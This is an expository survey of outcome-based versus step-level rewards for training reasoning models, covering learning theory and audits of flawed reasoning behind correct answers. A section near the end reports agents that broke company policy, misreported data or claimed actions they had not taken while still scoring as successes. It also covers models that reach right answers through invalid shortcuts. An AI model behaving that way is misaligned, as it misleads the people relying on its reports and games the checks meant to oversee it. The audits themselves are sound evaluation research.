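More data removes the variance but not the bias. With unlimited data, the squared bias for bags of four is 0.56, because the instance-level loss shrinks every estimated effect to a quarter of its true size. This shrinkage occurs because three-quarters of each instance's label comes from unrelated instances. The bias is fairly harmless, since shrinking all the effects equally does not change which instances score highest.

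That reassurance depends on the bags being random, and documents are not random collections of claims. If true claims about obscure people usually appear alongside false ones, a model trained with the instance-level loss will score the true ones too low. The bag-level loss can avoid this error, but only under the constancy assumption. With a single yes-or-no feature, such as whether a claim has a citation, minimising the bag-level squared loss is Goodman's regression.

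Javanmard and colleagues also propose multiplying the penalty by a number ρ between 0 and 1. On a set of Boston house prices, the best ρ was 0 for bags of 80 houses, 1 for bags of 240, and somewhere in between for intermediate sizes. Larger bags mean fewer labels, so reducing variance helps more.

### Recovering step rewards in simulated tasks

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, applied these ideas to agents, treating each trajectory as a bag and each step as an instance. Each trajectory's label was its return, the sum of the rewards for all its steps, and they trained models to estimate each step's reward from these labels.

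The experiments used five simulated tasks in which the reward for a step depended on what had happened earlier. In the Key task, an agent moving around a square earned 1 for each step it spent in a treasure zone after collecting a key from another zone. The models' input included the agent's position but not whether it had the key. The other tasks involved a treasure that was harmful for the first 50 steps, a moving treasure, a charging zone, and a spacecraft that had to land, wait, take off and hover.

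A program with access to the true rewards labelled the trajectories, so the researchers could check the models' step rewards against the true ones. They compared four models, and the table gives the mean squared errors on the Key task.

| Model | Error on return | Error on step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each step alone, then adds | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Predicts the return from a memory of the whole trajectory | 0.360 | 0.010 |
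| Scores each step from memory, then adds | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| Scores each step from memory and the current step, then adds | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The second model had no step scores during training, so Early and colleagues calculated them afterwards from the change in its predicted return at each step. It predicted returns about as well as the fourth model, but its error on step rewards was ten times the fourth model's and only slightly smaller than that of the model with no memory. Despite Jang and Kwon's result, scoring steps from memory worked here because the true reward depended on the agent's history.

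The difference affected new agents trained on the learned rewards. On the spacecraft task, the second model was again the best at predicting returns, but agents trained with it almost never learned to hover. Only agents trained with the fourth model learned to hover reliably. They outperformed agents trained on the true rewards, perhaps because the fourth model's memory, which the agents also received as input, was easier to learn from. This task was less stable than the others, and the reported prediction errors cover only the best five of ten training runs for each model.

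The fourth model also tolerated noisy labels. Early and colleagues had to swap at least 30% of the labels between trajectories before it did as badly as the memoryless model did with clean labels, except on step rewards in the task with the initially harmful treasure.

These conditions were much more favourable than those in which developers train reasoning models. A return measures the total reward the steps earned, which is more informative than a pass or fail mark that records only whether anything went fatally wrong. The data were also unusually varied. For the Key task, the researchers generated trajectories from random moves and selected 5,000 of them, so that exactly half reached the treasure with the key, a quarter had the key but missed the treasure, and a quarter never found the key. This mixture separates the effect of the key from that of the treasure, but the researchers had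 to know in advance which events mattered in order to select it.

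## Reinforcement learning theory: when a reward for the whole attempt is enough

Training a model to succeed more often may not require any judgement about individual steps, although finding the wrong step in a failed solution does. In reinforcement learning, a single reward for the whole attempt mislabels many steps, but the resulting updates can still improve the model on average.

### How wrong labels average out

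A policy is a model's rule for choosing its next step. In each state s, which for a language model is the text so far, it gives every possible step a a probability π(a | s). Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, change the model's parameters in the direction

∇J = E[(R − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

Here J is the average reward, E is an average over attempts, R is the reward for the whole attempt, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change that would make step aₜ more likely. The same number, R − b, multiplies this term for every step in the attempt.

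Suppose a model starts half its attempts with move A and half with move B, and it succeeds 60% of the time after A and 40% of the time after B. With a reward of 1 for success and a baseline of 0.5, each move gets +0.5 when the attempt succeeds and −0.5 when it fails. Training penalizes A in 40% of its attempts, but A still averages 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1. B averages −0.1, although training rewards it in 40% of its attempts.

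The averaging needs many attempts to be reliable. With 25 attempts that start with A, there is about a 15% chance that failures outnumber passes, which would push the model away from the better move. With 100 attempts, the chance is about 2%.

The same reasoning applies to every step. Let Q(s, a) be the chance of success after taking step a in state s, and V(s) the chance of success before choosing a step. The step's advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). If we replace R − b with each step's advantage, the average in the formula stays the same. A reward for the whole attempt is therefore a noisy version of a process reward, and the noise averages to zero. But that process reward measures the step's effect on the chance of success, and a step can be wrong without lowering that chance.

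### Correctness and the chance of success

Suppose a model simplifies fractions either by dividing out a common factor or by the invalid trick of striking out a shared digit, and the training problems are 16/64, 19/95 and 26/65, where the trick happens to work. The valid method is longer, and the model makes slips that limit its success rate to 90%. If the model uses both methods equally often, the baseline is 0.95, so the invalid method's average reward is 0.05 above the baseline and the valid method's is 0.05 below. Further attempts at these problems make it more certain that the model learns the invalid method. Adding a problem such as 36/64 would help, because striking out the 6s gives 3/4 instead of 9/16.

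In two of the four cases below, a step's correctness label therefore disagrees with its value label, which measures how the step changes the chance of success.

| | Does not lower the chance of success | Lowers the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct step** | A useful deduction | A true statement that leads into a dead end |
| **Wrong step** | Striking out the 6s in 16/64 | A sign error that carries through to the answer |

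A step's correctness depends only on the step and what came before it, but its effect on the chance of success also depends on which model finishes the attempt. A correct but demanding first step may lower a weak model's chance of success and raise a strong model's.

Methods that infer step labels from final answers usually measure the chance of success, even when they are described as finding errors. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a scorer on final results and proves that the best possible scorer estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer from the steps so far. It then treats the first step where the score falls by more than a set threshold as the first error. Applied to the table, this rule would flag the true statement that leads to a dead end and miss the invalid cancellation.

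The chance of success may be the right target if people will use only the answer, but they need correct steps if they will also read or rely on the working, as with a proof.

### The cost of seeing only totals

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) challenged researchers' long-held expectation that learning from whole attempts is fundamentally harder than learning from steps. It did so for offline learning, where the learner has a fixed set of recorded attempts and cannot make new ones. The paper assumes that every step earns a reward and that the outcome label is the sum of those rewards. Its method fits a model of the step rewards to half of the attempts, so that the model's scores for each attempt add up as closely as possible to the recorded total. It then uses the model's scores as step rewards for the other half.

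For any new policy, the error in its estimated average reward is at most about

H^(3/2) × √(C log(M/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n the number of recorded attempts, M the number of candidate reward models, and δ the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some step in some state and how often the recorded attempts do.

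Earlier analyses often computed the same ratio over whole attempts, where it can be exponentially larger. Suppose an attempt has 20 steps with two options each, the recorded attempts choose at random, and the new policy always takes the first option. Half of the recorded attempts take the first option at any given step, so C is 2. Only about one recorded attempt in a million takes it at all 20 steps, so the ratio for whole attempts is about a million.

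Step coverage is enough even though errors in the fitted rewards can cancel within an attempt. For example, the fitted model might score the first half 0.3 too high and the second half 0.3 too low, and still get the total right. If many attempts reach the same midpoint by different routes, the first-half error must be close to 0.3 on all of those routes, or some of the totals would be wrong. The model will therefore make the same two errors on a new policy that passes through that midpoint, and they will cancel again.

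The theorem therefore guarantees good comparisons between policies but not good step scores. The fitted scores still contain the errors of 0.3 and would mislead a developer who used them to look for mistakes.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) calculates how many attempts a learner needs when it sees only the total reward for each one. With good data coverage, getting within ε of the best policy takes a number of attempts that grows as H⁴/ε² in the worst case, where H is the number of steps per attempt. The corresponding lower bound for learning from step rewards is H³/ε², so learning from totals might require about 50 times as many attempts when each has 50 steps. In the paper's hardest case, the learner always knows which state each action leads to and has only two actions to choose from, so the extra attempts are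 needed entirely because the step rewards are combined into one number.

Both teams extend their results to preferences between two attempts, the usual labels for training reward models. Jia and colleagues' error bound for preferences contains a factor of e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. This factor is about 7 when V is 1 and about 22,000 when V is 5. When one attempt is much better than the other, people almost always choose it, so it is hard to tell from their choices how much better it is.

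Good coverage is hard to achieve for language models. If the state is all the text so far, two attempts share a state only if they are identical up to that point. The final state then contains the whole attempt, so step coverage becomes no better than trajectory coverage, as Jia and colleagues point out. In the 20-step example, C would rise from 2 to about a million. Treating different wordings of the same argument as one state would improve coverage, but only if the rest of the attempt depends on the argument's content and not on its wording.

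### Turning success rates into step rewards

A developer who can restart attempts from any step can estimate Q and V directly from rollouts. Jia and colleagues prove that any policy's advantages (Q − V) can serve as process rewards, because a new policy that maximises their sum also maximises the true reward. Q-values lack this property, although several methods use them as step rewards.

Suppose the policy that generates the rollouts chooses at random between first moves X and Y. After X, it chooses at random between a continuation that always succeeds and one that always fails. After Y, it succeeds 80% of the time whatever it does next. Its overall success rate is 65%.

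| Plan | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then the good continuation | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | −0.15 + 0.5 = 0.35 | 100% |
| Y, then either continuation | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.15 + 0 = 0.15 | 80% |

Adding Q-values favours Y because the sum counts Y's high early chance of success twice. The sums of advantages differ by 0.20, which is exactly the difference between the success rates. In the worst case that Jia and colleagues constructed, training on Q-values lowers the reward by at least a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 1.

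The first step of the best plan, X, has a negative advantage because the policy that generates the rollouts often fails after taking it. Someone who judged each step by its advantage alone would reject X. Adding the advantages over the whole attempt corrects this. For text, where a step leads to only one new state, the advantages in an attempt add up to its final reward minus the chance of success at the start. The advantages spread the outcome reward over the steps without changing what it rewards, so the invalid cancellation in 16/64 would still get credit.

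Estimating advantages also requires many rollouts. If the chance of success is near 50%, it takes 100 rollouts from one state to get a standard error of 5 percentage points. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that repeated rollouts from one state are impractical for robots, which cannot return at will to the middle of a task. Language models can restart from any line of text, and training methods such as VinePPO use this ability.

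### When totals hide the useful information

An online learner chooses what to try next, so it can collect the data it lacks, but it also has to find out which data those are. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an online algorithm that learns from only the total reward for each attempt. For attempts of H steps, the number of attempts it needs grows with H³ and with coverability, which measures how well the best possible dataset could cover every policy under consideration. This is within about a factor of H of the number needed by a comparable algorithm that receives a reward for each step.

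The algorithm chooses its step rewards and its estimates of future reward together, favoring optimistic combinations that fit the data. Chen and colleagues show that fitting the step rewards first can fail. In their example, the first of two steps always earns 0.20, and the second earns 0.20 for action 1 or 0.19 for action 2. An incorrect reward model assigns 0 to the first step, 0.38 to action 1, and 0.39 to action 2.

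Both models predict a total of 0.39 for action 2, so a learner that has tried only action 2 cannot tell them apart. If it adopts the incorrect model, it will never try action 1. It loses only 0.01 per attempt, but the loss continues indefinitely because repeating action 2 never shows which model is correct. The optimistic algorithm would try action 1 because a total of 0.40 is still possible.

Chen and colleagues also constructed a two-step problem in which learning from totals is exponentially harder. The learner has to find a hidden direction in a space of d dimensions by trying directions from a list. Let x be the similarity between the direction it tries and the hidden one, with x = 1 for an exact match. The average rewards are:

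- first step: (1 + x + max(0, x − b)) / 3
- second step: (1 − x) / 3
- total: (2 + max(0, x − b)) / 3

The threshold b is high enough that only the hidden direction exceeds it. A learner that sees the second reward can tell how close each try was, so the number of attempts it needs grows only as d². The two x terms cancel in the total. With b = 2/3, every wrong direction has an average total of 2/3 and the right one has 7/9, so a learner that sees only totals has to test the directions one by one. The list can contain 1.5^(d/2) directions, or about 640 million when d is 100.

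The researchers designed the two rewards to cancel exactly, which would be unusual in practice. Their example still shows that totals are not always nearly as good as step rewards, even when attempts are very short.

### How the signal from early steps fades

In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi asks how many final results a learner needs to tell whether one step was good or bad. Later steps make this harder because they can make up for a bad step or undo a good one, so attempts that were once clearly different may end in similar ways.

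A contraction rate η, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the difference survives each later step. If Δ² is the difference between the situations just after a good and a bad version of step t (measured by a quantity called χ²-divergence), then the difference in final results is at most η^(H−t) Δ². The number of results needed grows in inverse proportion to this. With n results, a learner can judge steps only up to a certain distance from the end, which Emadi calls the critical horizon:

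H_crit ≈ ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

The paper's main example is a chip factory with 50 production stages. With 10,000 test wafers, Δ² = 0.2 and η = 0.85, the horizon is about 47 steps, so final tests cannot show whether the earliest stages worked properly, and the factory needs at least one check along the way. If η is 0.90, the horizon is about 72 steps and final tests may be enough, though the formula gives only an upper limit.

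To see what a rate of 0.85 means, suppose an attempt is either on track or off track, each step has a 4% chance of switching it, and it passes if it ends on track. The contraction rate is then (1 − 2 × 0.04)², or about 0.85. Even if a good first step always puts the attempt on track and a bad one always puts it off track, after 47 more steps the chance of passing is about 51% following a good first step and 49% following a bad one.

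Extra data extends the horizon slowly. At a rate of 0.85, doubling the number of results adds about four steps. Emadi tested the formula on simulated chains with ten states, 1,000 results for each possibility and a rate of 0.7. Accuracy in judging a step fell from 89% one step before the end to chance about 23 steps before it, slightly short of the predicted limit of 26. Emadi set the rates in these simulations in advance, so the test checks the mathematics and not how quickly signals fade in language models. The paper leaves estimating η from data to future work.

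Running several rollouts from the same point helps less than their number suggests if their results are correlated. With W rollouts and a correlation of ρ between their results, the effective number is

W / (1 + (W − 1)ρ)

which can never exceed 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.2, ten rollouts are worth 3.6 independent ones, 100 are worth 4.8, and no number is worth more than 5. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 and found that 16 rollouts were worth about 2.2. Sampling more randomly makes rollouts less alike, but it can also make the signal fade faster.

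This limit matters when a developer wants to learn something general from a few starting points, since rollouts from one hard problem mostly show that the problem is hard. The paper also notes that rollouts sampled independently from one fixed point have no such correlation, so the estimated chance of success from that point keeps improving as rollouts are added. But if the difference in the chance of success between a good and a bad step has shrunk to two percentage points, it would take about 5,000 rollouts from each to make that difference twice its standard error.

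Checking intermediate steps is more effective, because the signal then has to travel only as far as the next check. If the signal fades at a constant rate, spacing the checks evenly works best for the step that is hardest to judge. With a horizon of 47 steps, a 200-step process would need at least four checks, rather than one at every step. In a simulation with 20 steps and three checks, even spacing gave a worst-case error of 0.41, compared with 0.69 to 0.77 for the three other arrangements.

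### When every step must hold

A proof is valid only if every step is valid, so its overall label is the product of its step labels (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), not their sum.

A lock with 20 two-way switches shows how this affects learning. The lock opens only if every switch is in the right position. Suppose someone sets the switches at random many times and labels each try only by whether the lock opened. Each position of every switch appears in about half the tries, so step coverage is excellent. But the lock opens about once in a million tries, and the failed tries provide almost no information. With a separate label for each switch, one try would reveal the whole combination.

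Ren and Xie prove that, for results of this kind, an offline learner may need a number of attempts that grows as 2^H, where H is the number of steps in an attempt, even when step coverage is good and the effect of every action is known. For 20 steps, their bound implies that getting within 1/8 of the best success rate can take more than 260,000 attempts. They also define a coefficient that measures how strongly a change in the step rewards affects the final results. When the effect is strong enough and some further conditions hold, the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with the number of steps.

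Step labels solve the information problem, but a developer still has to combine them into one objective. *The Critical Horizon* argues that adding them is wrong when every step must be correct. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time averages 99 correct steps out of 100, but the chance that all 100 are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

That calculation shows that the sum can be high when the success rate is low, but not that maximising the sum leads to a different model than maximising the product. If all steps are independent and equally accurate, greater accuracy raises both. The two objectives can favour different models when errors cluster. Suppose one model makes exactly one error in every 100-step proof, while another writes half its proofs perfectly and makes ten errors in each of the rest. The first averages 99 correct steps but never produces a valid proof. The second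 averages 95, but half its proofs are valid, so it scores lower on the sum and higher on the product.

The product is harder to train on than the sum. If each of H steps has accuracy p, the product's gradient is p^(H−1) times the sum's. For 100 steps at 95% accuracy, that factor is about 0.006, so the model would barely learn. Emadi suggests starting with the sum and shifting weight to the product as accuracy improves. Min-form credit assignment, which values an attempt by its worst step, is another alternative to the sum.

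Emadi also used an automatic check of each calculation to score 50 language-model solutions to GSM8K problems. Eight had a wrong final answer even though at least 80% of their steps passed the check. This is weak evidence against adding step labels, because every step passed in six of the eight, so multiplying the labels would also have given those six a perfect score. The check missed errors in how the model set up the problem or extracted the answer, and combining the scores differently cannot reveal errors that the check missed.

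The objection to adding correctness labels, whose sum is the number of correct steps, does not apply to adding advantages. Advantages add up to the change in the chance of success, so maximising their sum gives the right policy even when one error makes the whole attempt fail.

### Why the results are compatible

The results differ in what the outcome label records, what the data cover and what the learner is trying to find out.

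| Result | Outcome label | Main condition | Extra cost without step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Sum of step rewards | Recorded attempts cover each step well | Polynomial in length |
| Ren and Xie, sums | Sum of step rewards | Recorded attempts cover each step well | About one factor of length |
| Chen and colleagues, general result | Sum of step rewards | Some dataset could cover every policy | About one factor of length |
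| Chen and colleagues, two-step problem | Sum of step rewards | Simple reward formula, but poor coverage | Exponential in the number of dimensions |
| Ren and Xie, products | Pass only if every step succeeds | Good step coverage, but passes may be very rare | Exponential in length |
| *The Critical Horizon* | Depends on the final state | Each later step blurs the difference | Exponential in distance from the end, for judging one step |

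Coverage explains the two results of Chen and colleagues. In their two-step problem, each first move leads to its own state, and no dataset can cover hundreds of millions of states well, so their general guarantee also allows an exponential number of attempts. A learner with step rewards can do much better by using the simple formula that links the second reward to the hidden direction.

The lock does not contradict Jia and colleagues' result either, because whether it opens is not a sum of rewards for individual switches. We could turn it into a sum by giving a reward only at the last switch and including in the state whether all the earlier switches are right. But random tries reach the last switch with the other 19 right only about once in 500,000 times, so coverage is very poor. A pass or fail label for a solution can be written as a sum in the same way, with every step reward in the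 theorem zero until the final answer. Those earlier rewards are zero whether or not the steps are correct, so the theorem does not help find trace errors.

*The Critical Horizon* attributes its disagreement with Jia and colleagues to coverage, which it describes as worsening exponentially with length. This explanation is plausible when the state is the full text, but the two analyses also measure different things. Emadi counts the results needed to judge a single step, whereas Jia and colleagues put an upper limit on the loss in average reward. If a good first step raises the chance of passing from 49% to 51%, a learner that gets it wrong loses only two percentage points. Such losses can add up over many steps, but when the signal is weak because a step hardly affects success, it does limited harm if success is the only goal. The weak signal is still a problem for an annotator who needs to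 know whether the step is true.

A step's effect can also grow as the model improves. When the other 19 switches are set at random, putting one switch in the right position raises the chance of opening the lock by about one in 500,000. Once the other 19 are right, that switch determines whether the lock opens. Rewards for whole attempts are therefore least useful where a model almost always fails. If it passes a task 1% of the time, about 92% of GRPO groups of eight attempts contain no pass. Every reward in such a group equals the group's average, so the model learns nothing from it.

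## Annotation studies: how often right results contain wrong steps

A reward for the final answer can reinforce a wrong step only if the step occurs in solutions that pass. To measure how often this happens, researchers have people or strong models check the steps of solutions whose final answers have already been graded. In these audits of mathematics and physics solutions, the share of right answers with flawed working ranges from under 4% to over half. The rate depends heavily on how hard the problems are and how strict the reader is.

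### ProcessBench

In 2022 Uesato and colleagues counted trace errors in solutions to school maths problems. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the count to olympiad problems, using 3,400 solutions by twelve open models from the Qwen and LLaMA families. Half of the solutions had a right final answer. Models start new paragraphs inconsistently, so the researchers used another model to redo the breaks and make each paragraph one complete step.

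Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics then looked for the earliest wrong step. An error could be a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept, or a missing condition or justification that affected the solution's validity. The annotators had reference solutions, because even doctoral students hesitated over the hardest problems without them. Three annotators read each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. The last two columns of the table show how often the first three agreed. The column for flawed solutions includes those with wrong final answers.

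| Problem set | Right answers read | With a wrong step | Agreement on flawed solutions | Agreement on sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school) | 200 | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 500 | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 500 | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The rate rose with difficulty for all the models, and none had a notably higher rate than the rest.

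Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions because no three annotators gave the same verdict. Annotators agreed less often on flawed solutions, where they also had to name the same step, so the discarded solutions were probably flawed more often than the rest. If 30% of the right answers to Omni-MATH problems were discarded, the true share with a wrong step could be from 36% to 66%.

### Audits of newer models

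The physics audit by Yeadon and colleagues covered GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are much stronger models. Of their 154 solutions with right answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, 24 (about 16%) contained an error. The audit counted any false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning as an error. It did not count plausible claims that lacked a proof, although ProcessBench could, so the two audits' rates are not directly comparable.

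Physicists read 174 of the 237 solutions, and two AI models debated all of them. The lead author then settled disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label. These rulings decided 16 of the 24 cases, so the 16% depends heavily on one person's judgement. In a pilot study with six annotators, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error but only 43% of the time on which step was the first wrong one, which is the judgement that step labels for training require. Their choices were within one step of each other 64% of the time.

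Mang and colleagues tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 questions chosen to elicit shortcuts. A small model trained on final answers had answered each question correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates probably overstate how often the models reason badly on ordinary questions.

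Some audits instead report the share of flawed solutions that still reach the right answer. In *GRACE* (2026), which tests whether models reason from a given text, this share was 49.5%. Sometimes the model ignored the text and relied on remembered facts that happened to match the answer key. In other cases it noticed a mistake and corrected its conclusion. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of right-answer solutions that contain an error. In the physics audit, the first rate was 22% (24 of 107 flawed solutions) and the second was 16%.

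Many wrong steps have no effect on the answer because the model abandons them. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which steps in a model's reasoning served as premises for later ones and found that most errors were not used to derive the final answer. This held whichever model did the annotation. The share of right answers that an audit reports as containing wrong steps therefore depends heavily on whether it counts abandoned errors.

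The share of passing solutions that contain a trace error also depends on solution length. In the ten-step example with harmless errors, that share was about 9.9%. With a hundred steps of the same quality, it would be about 65%. A model that writes longer solutions can therefore have a higher share without being less accurate per step.

### When a model does the marking

A training run produces too many solutions for experts to read. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead used a small model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as the judge. It checked each solution three times for accurate and complete reasoning.

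Their metric modifies Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. CoT-Pass@K counts an attempt only if the judge also approves its chain of thought, meaning its written reasoning. If D of G attempts have both a right answer and approved reasoning, then for one question

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Suppose 10 of 100 attempts have the right answer and the judge approves two of those. Pass@10 is then 67%, but CoT-Pass@10 is only 19%.

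Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on final answers. Given enough attempts, the base model caught up on Pass@K. Other researchers had taken this kind of result as evidence that such training adds no new ability. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US math competition, the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K even with 1,024 attempts. Its lead was less clear on two easier problem sets, and it showed no improvement on a set with many physics problems.

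These results depend on the judge, which Wen and colleagues had checked by hand only on some of the hardest problems. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested the judge by planting errors. They altered each of 720 solutions with right answers in four ways, using problems posed in English, Turkish or Portuguese. The table shows how often the original judge and two larger ones approved the altered solutions.

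| Change to the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number near the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | about 85% | about 92% | about 87% |
| Final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer, everywhere it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

None of the judges reacted to a wrong number in the middle of a solution. The two larger judges usually rejected a wrong final answer, but did so less often when the same wrong number appeared throughout the solution. They seem to have checked mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. The original judge approved most wrong answers in both cases.

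Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps used the altered number, so some of the planted errors may have been trivial. The base model's own mistakes could be much larger. In one example from Wen and colleagues, the model treated a rhombus as a square and still got the right answer, 480. A judge might catch that kind of error but miss a changed digit. CoT-Pass@K may therefore filter out some bad reasoning, but a high score is poor evidence that every step is right.

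The metric also makes less difference for newer models. With Qwen3.6 as the judge and 64 attempts per question, requiring approved reasoning lowered scores by an average of 19.7 points for older models and 4.1 for newer ones. The newer models may reason better, but these results cannot establish that, because the judge approves almost any solution with a consistent right answer.

Model judges can also flag errors that are not there. For *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, an expert checked 15 errors that a model judge had flagged in correct answers and confirmed only seven. When the judge was combined with an automatic arithmetic check, 70% of the flags were right, but they covered only 36% of the flawed steps. At those rates, 100 flags would include 70 of about 194 flawed steps, so the number of flags would be roughly half the number of flawed steps. Mang and colleagues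 had better results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose verdicts on whole solutions matched human experts' verdicts with an F1 score of 0.90.

### Competition proofs

People who grade proofs read every line but usually give a single mark for the whole proof. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) graded models' proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and the best model scored about 30% while most scored under 5%.

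Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had 13 judges mark 5,062 proofs by six models. The judges were former participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or finalists in their countries' selection for it. They accepted 43% of the proofs, under guidelines that allowed minor omissions. For 112 problems with a definite final answer, the researchers kept only solutions with the correct answer and asked whether the proof was also valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy when a valid proof was also required, and o3 lost almost 30%.

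Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. From this, Dekoninck and colleagues estimated that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. If that error rate were the same for valid and invalid proofs, a true rate of 3% invalid proofs would appear as 8%, and a true rate of 28% would appear as 30%. Judges' errors therefore matter most for the strongest models, which produce few invalid proofs.

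Current models do far better at proofs. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gave five models the six problems of the 2026 IMO, and Claude Fable 5 solved all of them. None of the weaker models solved Problem 3 in 18 runs with coding agents. A proof earned all seven points only if the argument was complete, and none if it relied on an unproved step. A different frontier model from the one that wrote the proof audited each run, and three past IMO medalists reviewed the audits.

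A solution can receive full marks even if some of its lines are false. Under one grading prompt in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a complete, correct solution earns seven points even if it also contains failed attempts. The threshold is looser still in research mathematics. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a test in which mathematicians accepted proofs with minor flaws that looked easy to repair. Some answers were so close to the threshold that the final scores were uncertain.

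Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, avoided line-by-line grading by asking models to prove statements known to be false. Any claimed proof must contain an error. On the August 2026 questions, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement, while the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, sometimes did. The test measures how readily a model claims a proof it doesn't have, but not how often its proofs of true statements contain wrong steps.

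### Agents that succeed by breaking rules

Audits of agents look for broken rules and false reports as well as faulty reasoning. In their τ-bench audit, Cao and colleagues counted a success as clean only if the agent obeyed the company's policy, described the policy and the customer's data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, followed the customer's wishes and answered every question. About 27% of GPT-5's successes failed this test, as did 76% of Mistral-Large-3's successes on retail tasks and 78% on airline tasks.

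The judge was GPT-5, but the researchers also read all 131 airline successes it had flagged and confirmed about 94% of them, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the high rates. They did not do the same for the successes it had not flagged, so we don't know how many violations GPT-5 missed. They also found a few accidental successes, in which the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could carry out an action.

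The test treats all violations as equally serious, so its rates depend on which rules it includes. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined episodes with a perfect score on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and found 723 violations. Of these, 449 broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. At least one such violation appeared in 128 of 140 Claude episodes, so counting that rule puts Claude's violation rate above 90%, though many customers would not notice whether the agent followed it. In another 11 cases, the agent did a calculation itself instead of using the required tool, including one where it correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507.

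### How much of a failed attempt was correct

Fewer studies measure the opposite error, where correct steps are labelled wrong because the solution failed. ProcessBench gives partial evidence because its annotators marked the first error. A large share of first errors fell in the first four steps in GSM8K and MATH, and between the second and sixth steps in the two olympiad sets. Flawed solutions averaged between five and nine steps. If the first error is in step five of nine, at least four correct steps are mislabelled.

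First errors will fall more often in the first half of a solution than in the second even if a model is equally reliable at every step, because later errors are often not the first. With ten steps and a constant 5% chance of error at each, 56% of flawed solutions have their first error in the first half.

Steps after the first error are harder to label. If a model finds x = 2 when x is 3, its later algebra may be valid but use the wrong number. Zheng and colleagues considered the correctness of such steps debatable and did not label them. The percentage of correct steps also depends on how the annotator divides the text. A solution with one wrong line is 80% correct if it is split into five steps and 95% correct if it is split into twenty.

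*EngTrace* instead counts milestones, which are intermediate results that a solution should reach. It measures how many appear in solutions with wrong final answers. To estimate how many would match by chance, it also compares each solution with the milestones of another version of the same problem.

### Why a high rate need not mean harmful training

Even if many right answers come from unsound reasoning, training on final answers may improve the reasoning. Wen and colleagues prove that if sound solutions are more likely than unsound ones to reach the right answer, and groups are large, GRPO on average gives sound solutions a positive weight and unsound ones a negative weight.

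Suppose sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time (α = 0.9), unsound ones do so 30% of the time (β = 0.3), and half of a model's solutions are sound. A quarter of its right answers then have unsound reasoning, but the average weights are +0.61 for sound solutions and −0.61 for unsound ones. But the theorem averages over all unsound solutions, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge exceptions. A shortcut like striking out the 6s in 16/64 would get an average weight of +0.71, more than sound reasoning gets, if it produced the right answer 95% of the time.

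They also applied their judge throughout a training run. The share of right answers whose reasoning the judge approved rose steadily. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still had flawed reasoning. Further training on such questions does little to remove the flaws, because when every attempt in a GRPO group passes, every attempt gets zero weight.

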